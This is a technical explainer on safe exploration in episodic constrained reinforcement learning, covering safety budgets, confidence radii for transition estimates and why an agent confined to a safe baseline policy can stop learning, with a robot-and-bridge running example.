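# Safe exploration in episodic reinforcement learning and the need to visit enough state-action pairs

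## Learning in episodes under a safety budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns how to act by trial and error. In many settings where engineers would like to use it, such as road traffic, power grids and medical treatment, some errors are unacceptable. Safe exploration is the problem of learning in these settings without breaking a safety requirement while learning. The agent sees the effects only of the actions it takes, and the safety requirement limits which actions it may take before it knows their effects. How much it can still learn depends on how safety is defined, and researchers use several definitions that sound alike but permit very different behaviour.

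### States, actions and policies

At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair, and the agent counts its data separately for each pair. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$, and these probabilities together form the transition model. Each step also produces a reward, a number the designer wants to be large, and a cost, a number between 0 and 1 that represents harm or the use of a scarce resource.

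In the episodic setting, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon, and then restarts from the same initial state. Each run is an episode, and learning lasts for $K$ episodes. A policy assigns a probability to each action for every state and every step of the episode. Before each episode, the agent's planner computes a policy from the estimated transition model. The agent follows this policy for the whole episode, records which state followed each state-action pair, and updates its estimates.

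Suppose a robot has to get past a ravine. It has three states (start, across, fallen), two actions (road, bridge) and a horizon of $H = 2$. The road earns a reward of 0.4 and always gets the robot across. The bridge is quicker and earns 1, but with probability $q$ the robot falls and incurs a cost of 1. At the second step the robot is either across or fallen, and its action has no effect. The robot knows all of this except $q$.

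### Reward within a budget

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Over one episode, a policy $\pi$ has expected total reward $V_r^\pi$ and expected total cost $V_c^\pi$. The task is to maximise $V_r^\pi$ subject to $V_c^\pi \le C$, where the budget $C$ is the largest expected total cost allowed per episode. One example in *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) is a wireless transmitter that must keep its average radiated power below a ceiling to protect its users' health and conserve its battery.

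Let the robot's budget be 0.1. A policy that takes the bridge with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.6p$ and has an expected cost of $pq$. The reward rises with $p$, so the best safe policy uses the largest $p$ that keeps the expected cost at or below 0.1. If $q = 0.05$, the robot should always take the bridge, for a reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.05. If $q = 0.5$, always taking the bridge has an expected cost of 0.5, five times the budget. The best safe policy then takes it with probability 0.2, for an average reward of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ and an expected cost of 0.1.

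With $q = 0.5$ the best policy is random, whereas an ordinary decision process without a cost limit always has a deterministic optimal policy. The robot has only two deterministic policies worth distinguishing. Always taking the road earns 0.4 and uses none of the budget, while always taking the bridge is unsafe. By choosing between the two at random with the right probabilities, the robot can use exactly the full budget.

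The constraint can also break the standard way of computing a policy. Without one, a planner can use the Bellman principle to work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state separately. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this may fail in a CMDP. All states share the same budget, so whether a high-cost action is worth taking in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in others, including states that the current episode will never reach.

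Linear programming does work, after a change of unknowns. Instead of searching over policies, the planner searches over visitation probabilities: $w_h(s,a)$ is the chance that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Most papers call these numbers the occupancy measure. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines them as the expected number of visits to the pair at that step, which comes to the same thing, since a pair can occur at most once at any one step. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the $w$'s, so the objective and the budget are linear. The other conditions are bookkeeping. No probability may be negative, all the probability at step 1 sits on the initial state, and the probability of being in a state at a later step must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before:

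$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{w \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} w_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} w_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le C, \\
& \sum_a w_1(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\{s = s_1\} \quad \text{for all } s, \\
& \sum_a w_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, w_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } h \ge 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s_1$ is the initial state, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in its braces holds and 0 otherwise. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is then the value for that state-action pair divided by the state's total. If the total is zero, this ratio is undefined, but any action will do because the policy never reaches that state.

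For the robot, the programme has $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ unknowns, nearly all of them trivial. At step 1, the pair (start, bridge) has probability $p$ and the pair (start, road) has $1-p$. At step 2, the state "fallen" has probability $pq$ and "across" has the rest. The transition model enters only through the flow condition, so an error in the model makes that condition wrong. If the planner uses $q = 0.05$ when the true value is 0.5, it computes an expected cost of 0.05 for always taking the bridge. This is well within the budget, so the planner chooses that policy, but its true expected cost is 0.5.

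### Safe in every episode, or safe in the end

A learner that does not know the transition model does not know which policies are within the budget either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state the strict requirement as follows. If $\pi_k$ is the policy that the agent runs in episode $k$, then

$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k} \le C \ \text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,K\big) \ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

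The single probability covers the whole of learning, so with $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95 per cent of learning runs must contain no episode in which the agent used an over-budget policy. The allowance exists because estimates can be wrong by chance. For example, a robot that crosses a bridge with $q = 0.5$ five times will avoid falling every time in about 3 per cent of cases. Algorithms therefore put a margin of error, called a confidence radius, around each estimate, wide enough to keep the chance of being misled in this way below $\delta$.

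The requirement involves chance in a second way, because the budget limits only the expected cost. A robot that takes the $q = 0.5$ bridge with probability 0.2 meets the requirement in every episode but still falls in one episode out of ten on average. The best policy even includes a bridge that always collapses, because taking it one time in ten has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and earns 0.46 instead of 0.4. It is odd to call this safe, and whether it is acceptable depends on how well the cost function and the budget describe the harm. Bura and colleagues similarly warn that their own method gives no guarantee about individual runs, and that a power system that enters a harmful state even for a small fraction of the time could trip its breakers.

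Much of the literature uses a weaker standard than safety in every episode. One such standard applies only to the final policy. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, count how many samples an algorithm needs before it can output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. They acknowledge that the agent violates the constraints while it learns, and give this as a reason to keep the number of samples low. One of their two algorithms samples every state-action pair equally often before it computes any policy. With $q = 0.5$, two hundred trial crossings mean about a hundred falls, and the final policy could still meet this standard. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*,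 distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring that all the intermediate policies be safe too.

Another standard allows violations during learning but bounds their total. The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues keep the total over $K$ episodes within a bound that grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$. Running a hundred times as many episodes raises this bound only about tenfold, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. But the total can keep growing as episodes are added, and no particular episode is guaranteed to be safe.

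How the overruns are totalled also matters. For their two computationally heavier algorithms, Efroni and colleagues bound the sum of the overruns alone. For the two lighter ones, they could bound only a signed sum, in which an episode under budget offsets an episode over it, an effect they call "error cancellations". Suppose the robot takes the road for forty episodes, leaving $40 \times 0.1 = 4$ units of budget unused, and then always takes the $q = 0.5$ bridge for ten episodes, each 0.4 over budget. The signed sum is zero, but the sum of the overruns is 4. The expected number of falls in the fifty episodes is five, the same as for a robot that used its full budget every time, but if every episode carries a different passenger, the last ten passengers bear all the risk. Under the strict requirement, unused budget lapses when the episode ends, so an agent cannot save it for risky exploration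 later.

A standard between these and the strict one requires the total violation to stay below a fixed number however long learning lasts. Liu and colleagues achieve this for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its constraint value, but not which policy it is. The more recent *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that begins with an estimation phase in which the policies may be unsafe. With high probability, every policy it runs afterwards is safe. If the phase lasts $t_s$ episodes and no constraint value can exceed $d$, the total violation is at most $d\,t_s$. This bound is much better than one that grows with $\sqrt{K}$, but the unsafe episodes come at the start, when the agent knows least and exploration is most dangerous.

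### Limits on episodes and limits on steps

A constraint is episode-wise if every policy the agent runs must keep its expected total cost for the episode within the budget. The term comes from *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with "instantaneous" constraints that must hold at every step. Under an instantaneous constraint, a low-cost step cannot make up for a high-cost one. The paper's example is a drone that can tolerate a burst of high energy use as long as its battery doesn't run out. A limit on each step would forbid the burst and so rule out many harmless flights.

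A constraint can limit either the total cost or the cost of each step, and either the expected cost or the actual cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations, which include most of these combinations. For the robot, a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost of each step has the same effect as a limit of 0.1 on the expected total, because only the second step can incur a cost. A limit of 0.1 on the actual cost, with probability 1, forbids the bridge for any $q$ above zero and lowers the best safe reward to 0.4. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies hard constraints of this kind, which apply even during training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as fields that need them.

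One can also limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In the robot's case this is the same as the budget on expected cost, since a fall has cost 1 and happens at most once. The two constraints can differ in longer episodes, where the robot may spend several steps in an unsafe state. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.1 on the expected number keeps the probability at or below 0.1. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to move from one formulation to the other. However, a robot can keep the probability below 0.1 and still exceed the budget. If it falls with probability 0.05 and then lies in the ravine for ten steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with a suitable cost function, the cumulative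 constraint implies the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it.

### What caution costs, and where the agent starts

The price of learning is the regret, the total reward lost over the $K$ episodes compared with running the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the beginning:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode tends to zero and the agent is, in that sense, learning. But low regret means little unless the agent is also safe, because, as Efroni and colleagues note, an unsafe policy can have negative regret. For example, a robot that always takes the $q = 0.5$ bridge earns $1 - 0.52 = 0.48$ more per episode than the best safe policy.

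An agent that must be safe from the first episode needs a safe policy to start with, so it is usually assumed to have a baseline policy that the designer already knows satisfies the constraint. This baseline usually earns little reward. Bura and colleagues assume that the agent knows both the baseline and its expected cost $C_b$, which must be strictly below the budget $C$. The difference $C - C_b$ is the slack. Kitamura and colleagues note that an agent that doesn't know $C_b$ can estimate it by running the baseline for a while. The Slater constant is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint, so the slack can never exceed it.

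The robot's baseline policy is to take the road every time. This policy has a cost of 0, so the slack is 0.1. The Slater constant is also 0.1, because no policy can have a negative cost. If the robot always took the road, its regret per episode would be 0.6 if $q = 0.05$ and 0.12 if $q = 0.5$. It could not tell which, because taking the road gives it no information about the bridge.

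## How visits turn into an estimate of the transitions

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities estimates them by counting. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that led to state $s'$. The estimate is the fraction of visits that led to $s'$:

$$
\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,\,N(s,a)\}} .
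$$

A robot that has fallen on 3 of 20 crossings estimates the bridge's $q$ at 0.15. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) use this estimate in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* for an agent with no safety constraint, and Bura et al. and Liu et al. use it under a budget. In the last two papers, the transition probabilities can change from one step of the episode to the next, so the agents keep a separate count for each step. A visit to a pair at step 3 then adds nothing to the estimate for the same pair at step 7, and with $S$ states and $A$ actions the agent has $S \times A \times H$ counts to fill.

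### Pairs without data

The maximum in the denominator is there only to prevent division by zero. For a pair that the agent has never tried, the formula returns zero for every next state. These zeros are not a probability distribution, since they add up to 0 instead of 1. In the robot's case, the estimated probabilities of falling off the bridge and of crossing it safely are both zero. A planner that used these estimates would compute an expected cost of 0 for always taking the bridge and would find it well within the budget. If the programmer had instead split the probability equally between "across" and "fallen", a default that also contains no information about the bridge, the same planner would compute an expected cost of 0.5 and reject the policy.

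Some papers avoid the problem by assumption. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019) studies a learner that must travel to every state to measure something there, such as the pollution at several sites. To avoid awkward limit cases, the paper assumes that the learner starts with one sample from each state. This is harmless for pollution, but an initial sample of the bridge would require somebody to have already risked crossing it.

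The estimate alone does not reveal whether it rests on ten thousand visits or on none, so the planner also needs its confidence radius.

### The radius for a single probability

Suppose the robot decides in advance to cross the bridge $n$ times. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 limits how far the observed fraction of falls, $\hat q$, is likely to be from $q$. Devroye (1991) gives a version for the number of successes in $n$ independent trials. Dividing that number by $n$ turns it into a statement about the fraction:

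$$
\Pr\big(|\hat q - q| > \varepsilon\big) \ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} .
$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius:

$$
\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .
$$

To estimate $q$ to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the robot needs $n \ge \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2) = 737.8$, or 738 crossings. If $q = 0.5$, about 369 of them end in the ravine. The radius is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it to 0.025 takes four times as many crossings, or 2,952.

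Hoeffding's inequality holds for every $q$, so it has to cover the worst case, $q = 0.5$, where the results vary most. Even there, it requires more crossings than necessary. The normal approximation that pollsters use gives about 385 crossings for $q = 0.5$ and only 73 for $q = 0.05$. But this approximation is poor when visits are few and falls are rare, as they usually are for a cautious learner. Proofs of safety therefore rely on inequalities that hold for every $n$, even though these require more visits.

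### The radius for a whole distribution

Most state-action pairs can lead to more than two states, and the agent then needs a radius for all the next-state probabilities together. The usual measure of error is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. It lies between 0 and 2. Weissman and colleagues bounded it in 2003, and Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, state the bound as follows for $S$ possible next states and $n$ visits:

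$$
\Pr\left( \big\|\hat P - P\big\|_1 \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^S-2)/\delta\big)}{n}} \right) \le \delta .
$$

The $2^S$ comes from counting groups of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any such group. There are $2^S - 2$ groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, whose probabilities are always 0 and 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated probability of any one group is too high by $\varepsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one group is at most the sum of these bounds. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

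With ten possible next states and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is about 0.45 after 100 visits and 0.045 after 10,000. With fewer than five visits, it exceeds 2, the largest possible distance, so the bound rules out no distribution. With only two possible next states, the formula gives exactly twice Hoeffding's radius. The two bounds are equivalent, because any error in $q$ causes an equal and opposite error in $1-q$, and the distance counts both.

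For large $S$ the radius grows roughly as $\sqrt S$. In 2017 Agrawal and Jia proposed a bound that did not depend on $S$, which would have meant that learners in large environments needed far fewer visits. Qian and colleagues argue that the bound may not be correct. They take next states that are all equally likely and show that, as $n$ grows, every quantile of the scaled error increases with $\sqrt S$. With twenty equally likely next states and 100 visits, the average L1 distance is about 0.34, whereas the proposed bound would keep it below 0.245 in 95 per cent of cases. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) obtains bounds with smaller constants by first bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and then converting the result to L1 distance.

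### Fewer visits when the outcome rarely varies

A bridge that almost never collapses gives nearly the same result every time, so fewer crossings should be enough to estimate its $q$. The full theorem of Weissman and colleagues, which *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) reproduces, contains a factor for lopsided distributions. For $q = 0.05$, it would cut the 738 crossings to about 450. But the factor depends on $q$, which the robot is trying to estimate.

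Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, get around this by using the variance of the sample itself. If $V_n$ is the sample variance of $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$
\text{true mean} - \text{sample mean} \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2V_n \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .
$$

This bound covers errors in one direction, so the robot applies it twice, with $\delta/2$ each time, to get a radius that covers both. After 738 crossings, the radius is 0.038 if the robot fell on 5 per cent of them and 0.068 if it fell on half. Hoeffding's radius is 0.05 in both cases, so the newer bound is better for rare falls and worse for frequent ones. The last term accounts for having to estimate the variance. It shrinks as $1/n$, so it matters little at large counts, but after ten crossings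 it alone is above 1 and the bound is useless. If the robot never falls, the sample variance is zero, so only this term remains and the radius reaches 0.05 after 206 crossings.

Some of the extra width arises because Maurer and Pontil, in their proof, divide $\delta$ equally between the error in the mean and the error in the variance. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), this makes the 95 per cent interval about 11 per cent longer than necessary in large samples.

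Bura and colleagues build their DOPE algorithm on this bound and apply it to each next state separately:

$$
\beta(s,a,s') = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big(1-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,L}{N(s,a)}} + \frac{14L}{3N(s,a)}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta} .
$$

For an untried pair, they replace $N(s,a)$ by 1, which makes the radius so wide that every distribution remains possible and the default estimate does no harm. The sum of these radii over all next states bounds the L1 distance. When there are many next states, most of them must have small probabilities, hence small variances and narrow radii, so the leading part of the sum grows only as $\sqrt S$. Liu and colleagues give every next state the same radius, whatever its estimated probability, so their sum grows in proportion to $S$. The proven regret bounds of the two algorithms differ by the same factor of $\sqrt S$.

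### Why a learner that keeps checking needs a wider radius

The figure of 738 crossings assumes that the robot fixes the number in advance and checks the result once, but a learning agent updates its estimates and plans again after every episode. At any one count, a 95 per cent interval may miss the true $q$ one time in twenty, and each further check is another chance to miss. If the robot keeps checking forever with a radius that shrinks exactly as $1/\sqrt n$, the true $q$ will almost surely fall outside the interval at some point.

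The agent also uses its results so far to decide whether to collect more. A robot that stops crossing the bridge after an unlucky run of falls is left with too high an estimate of the chance of falling, and it makes no later crossings that could correct the error. So the confidence radius has to be valid at any visit count where the agent might stop.

The standard remedy is the union bound again. If learning lasts 10,000 episodes, the number of crossings could be anywhere from 0 to 10,000, so the robot allows each possible count a failure probability of $\delta/10{,}000$. Hoeffding's formula then requires 2,580 crossings for a radius of 0.05, three and a half times as many as before. Because the formula depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm, the required number of crossings grows slowly with the number of episodes, and a million episodes would require 3,501.

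A real learner has to be right about every next state of every pair at every step, and the logarithm has to cover all of these. In Liu and colleagues' radius, $\sqrt{Z/N(s,a)}$, the logarithm is $Z = \ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)$. For the robot, with three states, two actions, two steps and 10,000 episodes, $Z$ is about 18.6, compared with $\ln 40 = 3.7$ for the single test. Bura and colleagues use $\delta$ several times, for the transitions, the rewards and costs, and the visit counts, so their overall guarantee holds with probability $1-5\delta$. For 95 per cent confidence overall, $\delta$ must be 0.01.

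The table compares how many crossings the robot needs for a radius of 0.05 around its estimate of $q$. The last three rows assume 10,000 episodes.

| Radius | If it falls on 5% of crossings | If it falls on 50% of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one test at a fixed count | 738 | 738 |
| Empirical Bernstein, one test at a fixed count | about 490 | about 1,250 |
| Hoeffding, valid at every count | 2,580 | 2,580 |
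| Liu and colleagues | about 7,400 | about 7,400 |
| Bura and colleagues | about 3,800 | about 9,700 |

The robot has only one unknown probability, so it doesn't need most of the protection in the last two rows. An agent in a larger environment would need it. The radii are still worst-case, though, and the typical error at these counts is much smaller.

### From errors in the model to errors in the cost

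The budget applies to the expected cost of a policy, so what matters in the end is how far errors in the transition probabilities shift that cost. The value-difference lemma, also known as the simulation lemma, gives the exact answer. Let $w_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the visitation probability of a pair at step $h$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in the real environment. Let $\hat V_{h+1}^\pi(s')$ be the expected cost from step $h+1$ to the end of the episode, starting in $s'$, as computed from the estimated model. If the costs of individual steps are known, then

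$$
V_c^\pi(\hat P) - V_c^\pi(P) = \sum_{h,s,a} w_h^\pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} \Big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a) - P_h(s'\mid s,a)\Big)\, \hat V_{h+1}^\pi(s') .
$$

The left-hand side is the error in the estimate of the policy's expected cost. The formula follows from computing this cost with a mixture of the two models, using the true transitions up to some step and the estimated ones from then on. The result is the estimated cost if the switch comes at the start and the true cost if it comes at the end. Moving the switch one step later changes only the transition at that step. The agent arrives there with its true visitation probabilities, and everything afterwards still follows the estimated model, so the cost changes by exactly one term of the sum over $h$. Adding up the changes for all $H$ steps gives the whole difference.

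Each pair's error therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy visits the pair and how much the remaining cost depends on the next state. No step costs more than 1, so the remaining cost lies between 0 and $H$, and Bura and colleagues bound a pair's contribution by its visitation probability times $H$ times its L1 distance. An identity in Qian and colleagues' paper shows that this bound can be halved. The estimated probabilities of a visited pair add up to 1, so overestimating the probabilities of some next states means underestimating others by the same total.

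Suppose there are ten possible next states, the horizon is ten steps, and the agent has tried a pair 100 times, so that the pair's L1 radius is 0.45. If the policy under evaluation reaches this pair in one episode out of a hundred, the error in the pair's estimated transitions can shift the expected cost by at most about 0.02. If the policy reaches it in every episode, the same error can shift the cost by 2.2, more than a fifth of the largest possible total. Errors at successive steps also add up. Even with 10,000 visits to every pair, the errors over ten steps could total about 2.2, because the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

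The actual error is usually smaller, because this worst case requires the errors at every step to favour the same costly or harmless states. If the remaining costs did not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality would apply directly to their average over the next state, and the factor of $\sqrt S$ would disappear. But the agent computes them from the same estimates, for a policy that its planner chose because it looks good under those estimates. A planner that searches through many policies tends to find ones whose costs the model underestimates, so the errors may not cancel.

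The lemma also holds with the two models exchanged, so that the visitation probabilities come from the estimated model and the remaining costs from the true one. This version is useful in practice because the agent can compute the estimated visitation probabilities, but not the true ones, and it knows that the remaining costs are at most $H$. It can therefore work out how wrong a policy's predicted cost might be before running the policy. Bura and colleagues use this approach to prove that their algorithm is safe, and planners add the same quantities to rewards as bonuses and to costs as penalties.

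For the robot, only one term of the sum is nonzero. A policy that takes the bridge with probability $p$ visits the pair (start, bridge) with probability $p$, and the cost afterwards is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise, so the error in the expected cost is $p(\hat q - q)$.

Suppose $q = 0.5$ and the robot has taken the road in all of its first 10,000 episodes, so its estimate $\hat q$ is still the default of zero. If the policy always takes the road, $p = 0$ and the predicted cost is exactly right, as it would be for any $\hat q$. If the policy takes the bridge with probability 0.2, the predicted expected cost is 0, but the true one is 0.1, which is the entire budget. If the policy always takes the bridge, the predicted cost is again 0, but the true cost is 0.5. Another 10,000 trips along the road would confirm the model's prediction for the road every time and leave the count for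 the bridge at zero.

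## Why an agent that follows only its current safe policy stops learning

A robot that only ever takes the road is in a loop. It avoids the bridge because it has no data on it, and it has no data because it avoids it. The same happens to any agent that meets four conditions:

1. The agent gets data on a state-action pair only by visiting that pair.
2. Its current safe policy gives some pairs a visitation probability of zero.
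3. Without new data, its estimates for those pairs never change.
4. While those estimates stay the same, its planner has no reason to choose a policy that visits the pairs.

The agent then runs the same policy in the next episode, and all four conditions still hold.

Condition 1 excludes other ways of learning. A robot that could watch others cross the bridge would learn about $q$ without leaving the road. A robot could also learn about $q$ from the road if its designer knew how the two routes were related, for example that frost makes both equally slippery. In the usual CMDP, the agent has no such knowledge. Each state-action pair has its own transition probabilities, and data on one pair provide no information about another.

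Condition 2 holds for any deterministic policy in a state that offers a choice. The policy takes the same action every time in that state, so the agent cannot compare it with the alternatives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the problem of maintaining exploration. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes a milder form, "inadequate exploration", in which the policy rarely reaches some states. The agent's estimates of future cost from those states may then be very inaccurate, and a planner that relies on them may make serious errors.

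Condition 3 follows from the counting formula. The bridge's visit count stays at zero, so its confidence radius stays too wide for the agent to rule anything out.

Designers have the most control over condition 4, because they can build a planner that treats a lack of data as a reason to act. A planner that treats the default estimate of zero as accurate also breaks the loop, but only because it ignores the danger.

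### Two bridges, one set of data

A more careful analysis of the road data would not help the robot. Compare two environments that are identical except that $q = 0.05$ in one and $q = 0.5$ in the other. Let $D$ be everything the robot has recorded, including $N$ crossings and $F$ falls. Every other part of the record is equally probable in both environments and cancels out, which leaves

$$
\frac{\Pr(D \mid q = 0.05)}{\Pr(D \mid q = 0.5)} = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.5}\right)^{F} \left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{N-F} .
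$$

Each safe crossing multiplies this ratio by 1.9, and each fall divides it by 10. Five safe crossings in a row would be about 25 times as probable on the sound bridge as on the bad one. But if the robot has only taken the road, $N$ and $F$ are both zero and the ratio is exactly 1, however many trips it has made. If it initially assigned equal probability to the two values of $q$, it should still do so. Any other method of analysis gets the same input in both environments, so it gives the same output, or the same distribution of outputs if it is randomized.

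If $q = 0.5$, a policy that takes the bridge with probability above 0.2 is over budget. The robot must be safe with 95 per cent probability, so with only road data, it can switch to such a policy in at most 5 per cent of learning runs. Its road data are the same when $q = 0.05$, so it switches just as rarely then, even though the bridge is safe enough to use every time. In at least 95 per cent of runs, it therefore takes the bridge with probability at most 0.2 until it has crossed at least once.

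If the robot never leaves the road, its regret is 0.6 or 0.12 per episode, depending on $q$. This adds up to 6,000 or 1,200 over 10,000 episodes and keeps growing at the same rate forever. The robot cannot detect this regret from its own experience.

### No permission and no motive

An agent may keep to its safe policy because pessimistic estimates indicate that an untried state-action pair could violate the safety constraint. It may also do so because it has no reason to expect more reward from trying the pair than its current policy earns.

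The bridge is known to earn 1, but the robot cannot safely take it every time, because its data are consistent with every $q$ from 0 to 1, and at $q = 1$ always taking it would use ten times the budget.

A pessimistic robot need not avoid the bridge altogether, since taking it with probability 0.1 keeps the robot within its budget for any $q$. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly mixes an exploring policy with a safe baseline. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that methods of this kind rely on bounded violations and a known amount of slack.

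But an algorithm's penalty for missing data can be far larger than any possible harm. Bura and colleagues increase each pair's estimated cost by $H$ times the sum of its confidence radii. For the untried bridge, with 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.01$, this penalty is about 476. Even if the rest of the policy carried no penalty, the budget of 0.1 would allow only one crossing in about 4,800 episodes. Bura and colleagues also tested OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm by Liu and colleagues, and found it so pessimistic that it kept using its baseline policy for long stretches.

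Suppose the budget is raised to 1, so that every policy is safe, but the robot has no incentive to explore. The bridge's reward is unknown, and the program sets unknown rewards to zero. The planner therefore compares 0.4 for the road with 0 for the bridge and chooses the road every time.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analyse a similar learner that has no cost limit. This "greedy" learner always chooses the policy that looks best under the model that best fits its data. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the true model has a "decoy". A decoy is another model that the learner considers possible, whose best policy is not the best in reality but would produce the same data under both models. For the robot, a model in which the bridge earns only 0.3 is a decoy, because taking the road would then be the best policy and trips along the road would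 look the same as they do now.

The greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is one, the learner may follow the decoy's policy for ever, even if it starts with some data on every policy. In a standard example, two options each give a reward of 0 or 1, with a 90 per cent chance of 1 for the better option and 50 per cent for the other. The learner tries each once. One time in twenty, the better option gives 0 and the other gives 1, and the learner never tries the better one again. Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to episodic reinforcement learning with finitely many models and policies. They note that the probability of getting stuck may be very small, but the loss is permanent, so the expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The robot with the zero default has no data on the bridge and is certain to get stuck.

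The usual way to give the agent a motive is a bonus, an extra reward that the planner adds to rarely tried pairs. A bonus does not change what the agent is permitted to do. If the planner added 100 to the reward of the bridge, the bridge would look very attractive, but the planner could use it no more often than before because rewards do not appear in the budget constraint. Permission alone is not enough either, since an agent may have no motive to use it, as the robot with a budget of 1 shows.

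A planner could also permit more exploration by being as optimistic about costs as it is about rewards. Bura and colleagues warn that a policy chosen this way may meet the budget under the most favourable plausible model but exceed it in reality. With no data on the bridge, the most favourable value of $q$ is 0, so the robot would cross in every episode.

### A baseline that tries every action

A random policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state removes condition 2 for all the states it can reach. It also needs no incentive to explore, because it picks actions by chance. But its probability of reaching a distant state may be tiny.

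Suppose a robot has to pass ten doors to reach the last room of a corridor. At each door it tosses a coin and either goes through or returns to the entrance, and the episode is just long enough for ten doors. It reaches the last room in one episode out of 1,024 on average. Hoeffding's inequality required 738 trials for a radius of 0.05, and the robot needs about 756,000 episodes on average to enter the room that many times. With twenty doors and a correspondingly longer episode, its chance per episode is less than one in a million. In 99 per cent of learning runs of 10,000 episodes, it never reaches the room, so its data contain no information about what is there.

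Most safe baselines explore less than a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, since they give risky actions little or no probability. Bura and colleagues call the baseline "inexpert" and say it is insufficient to explore all the state-action pairs. The agent therefore cannot simply run the baseline until its model is accurate and then plan once.

Bertsekas suggests two remedies for inadequate exploration: starting many short runs from a varied set of states, and occasionally taking actions from another policy. Both are easy in a simulator. In the real world, starting a run halfway across the bridge would require someone to place the robot there, which is no safer than letting it walk there. Gammelli and colleagues consider it generally unrealistic, even without a safety constraint, to assume that episodes can start from every state-action pair. Occasional random actions are acceptable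 only if they are safe or the slack covers their expected cost.

### Learning inside a safe region

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) builds a method around random actions that are all meant to be safe. The agent should not enter any unsafe state during training, which is a stricter standard than a budget. A fixed behaviour policy collects the data. It need not earn much reward, but it must keep the agent among safe states and be random, so that the agent sees more than one action per state. The agent uses the data to learn a second policy, which is not used to collect data. When the behaviour policy is too unreliable to run, the agent learns from recorded safe runs instead.

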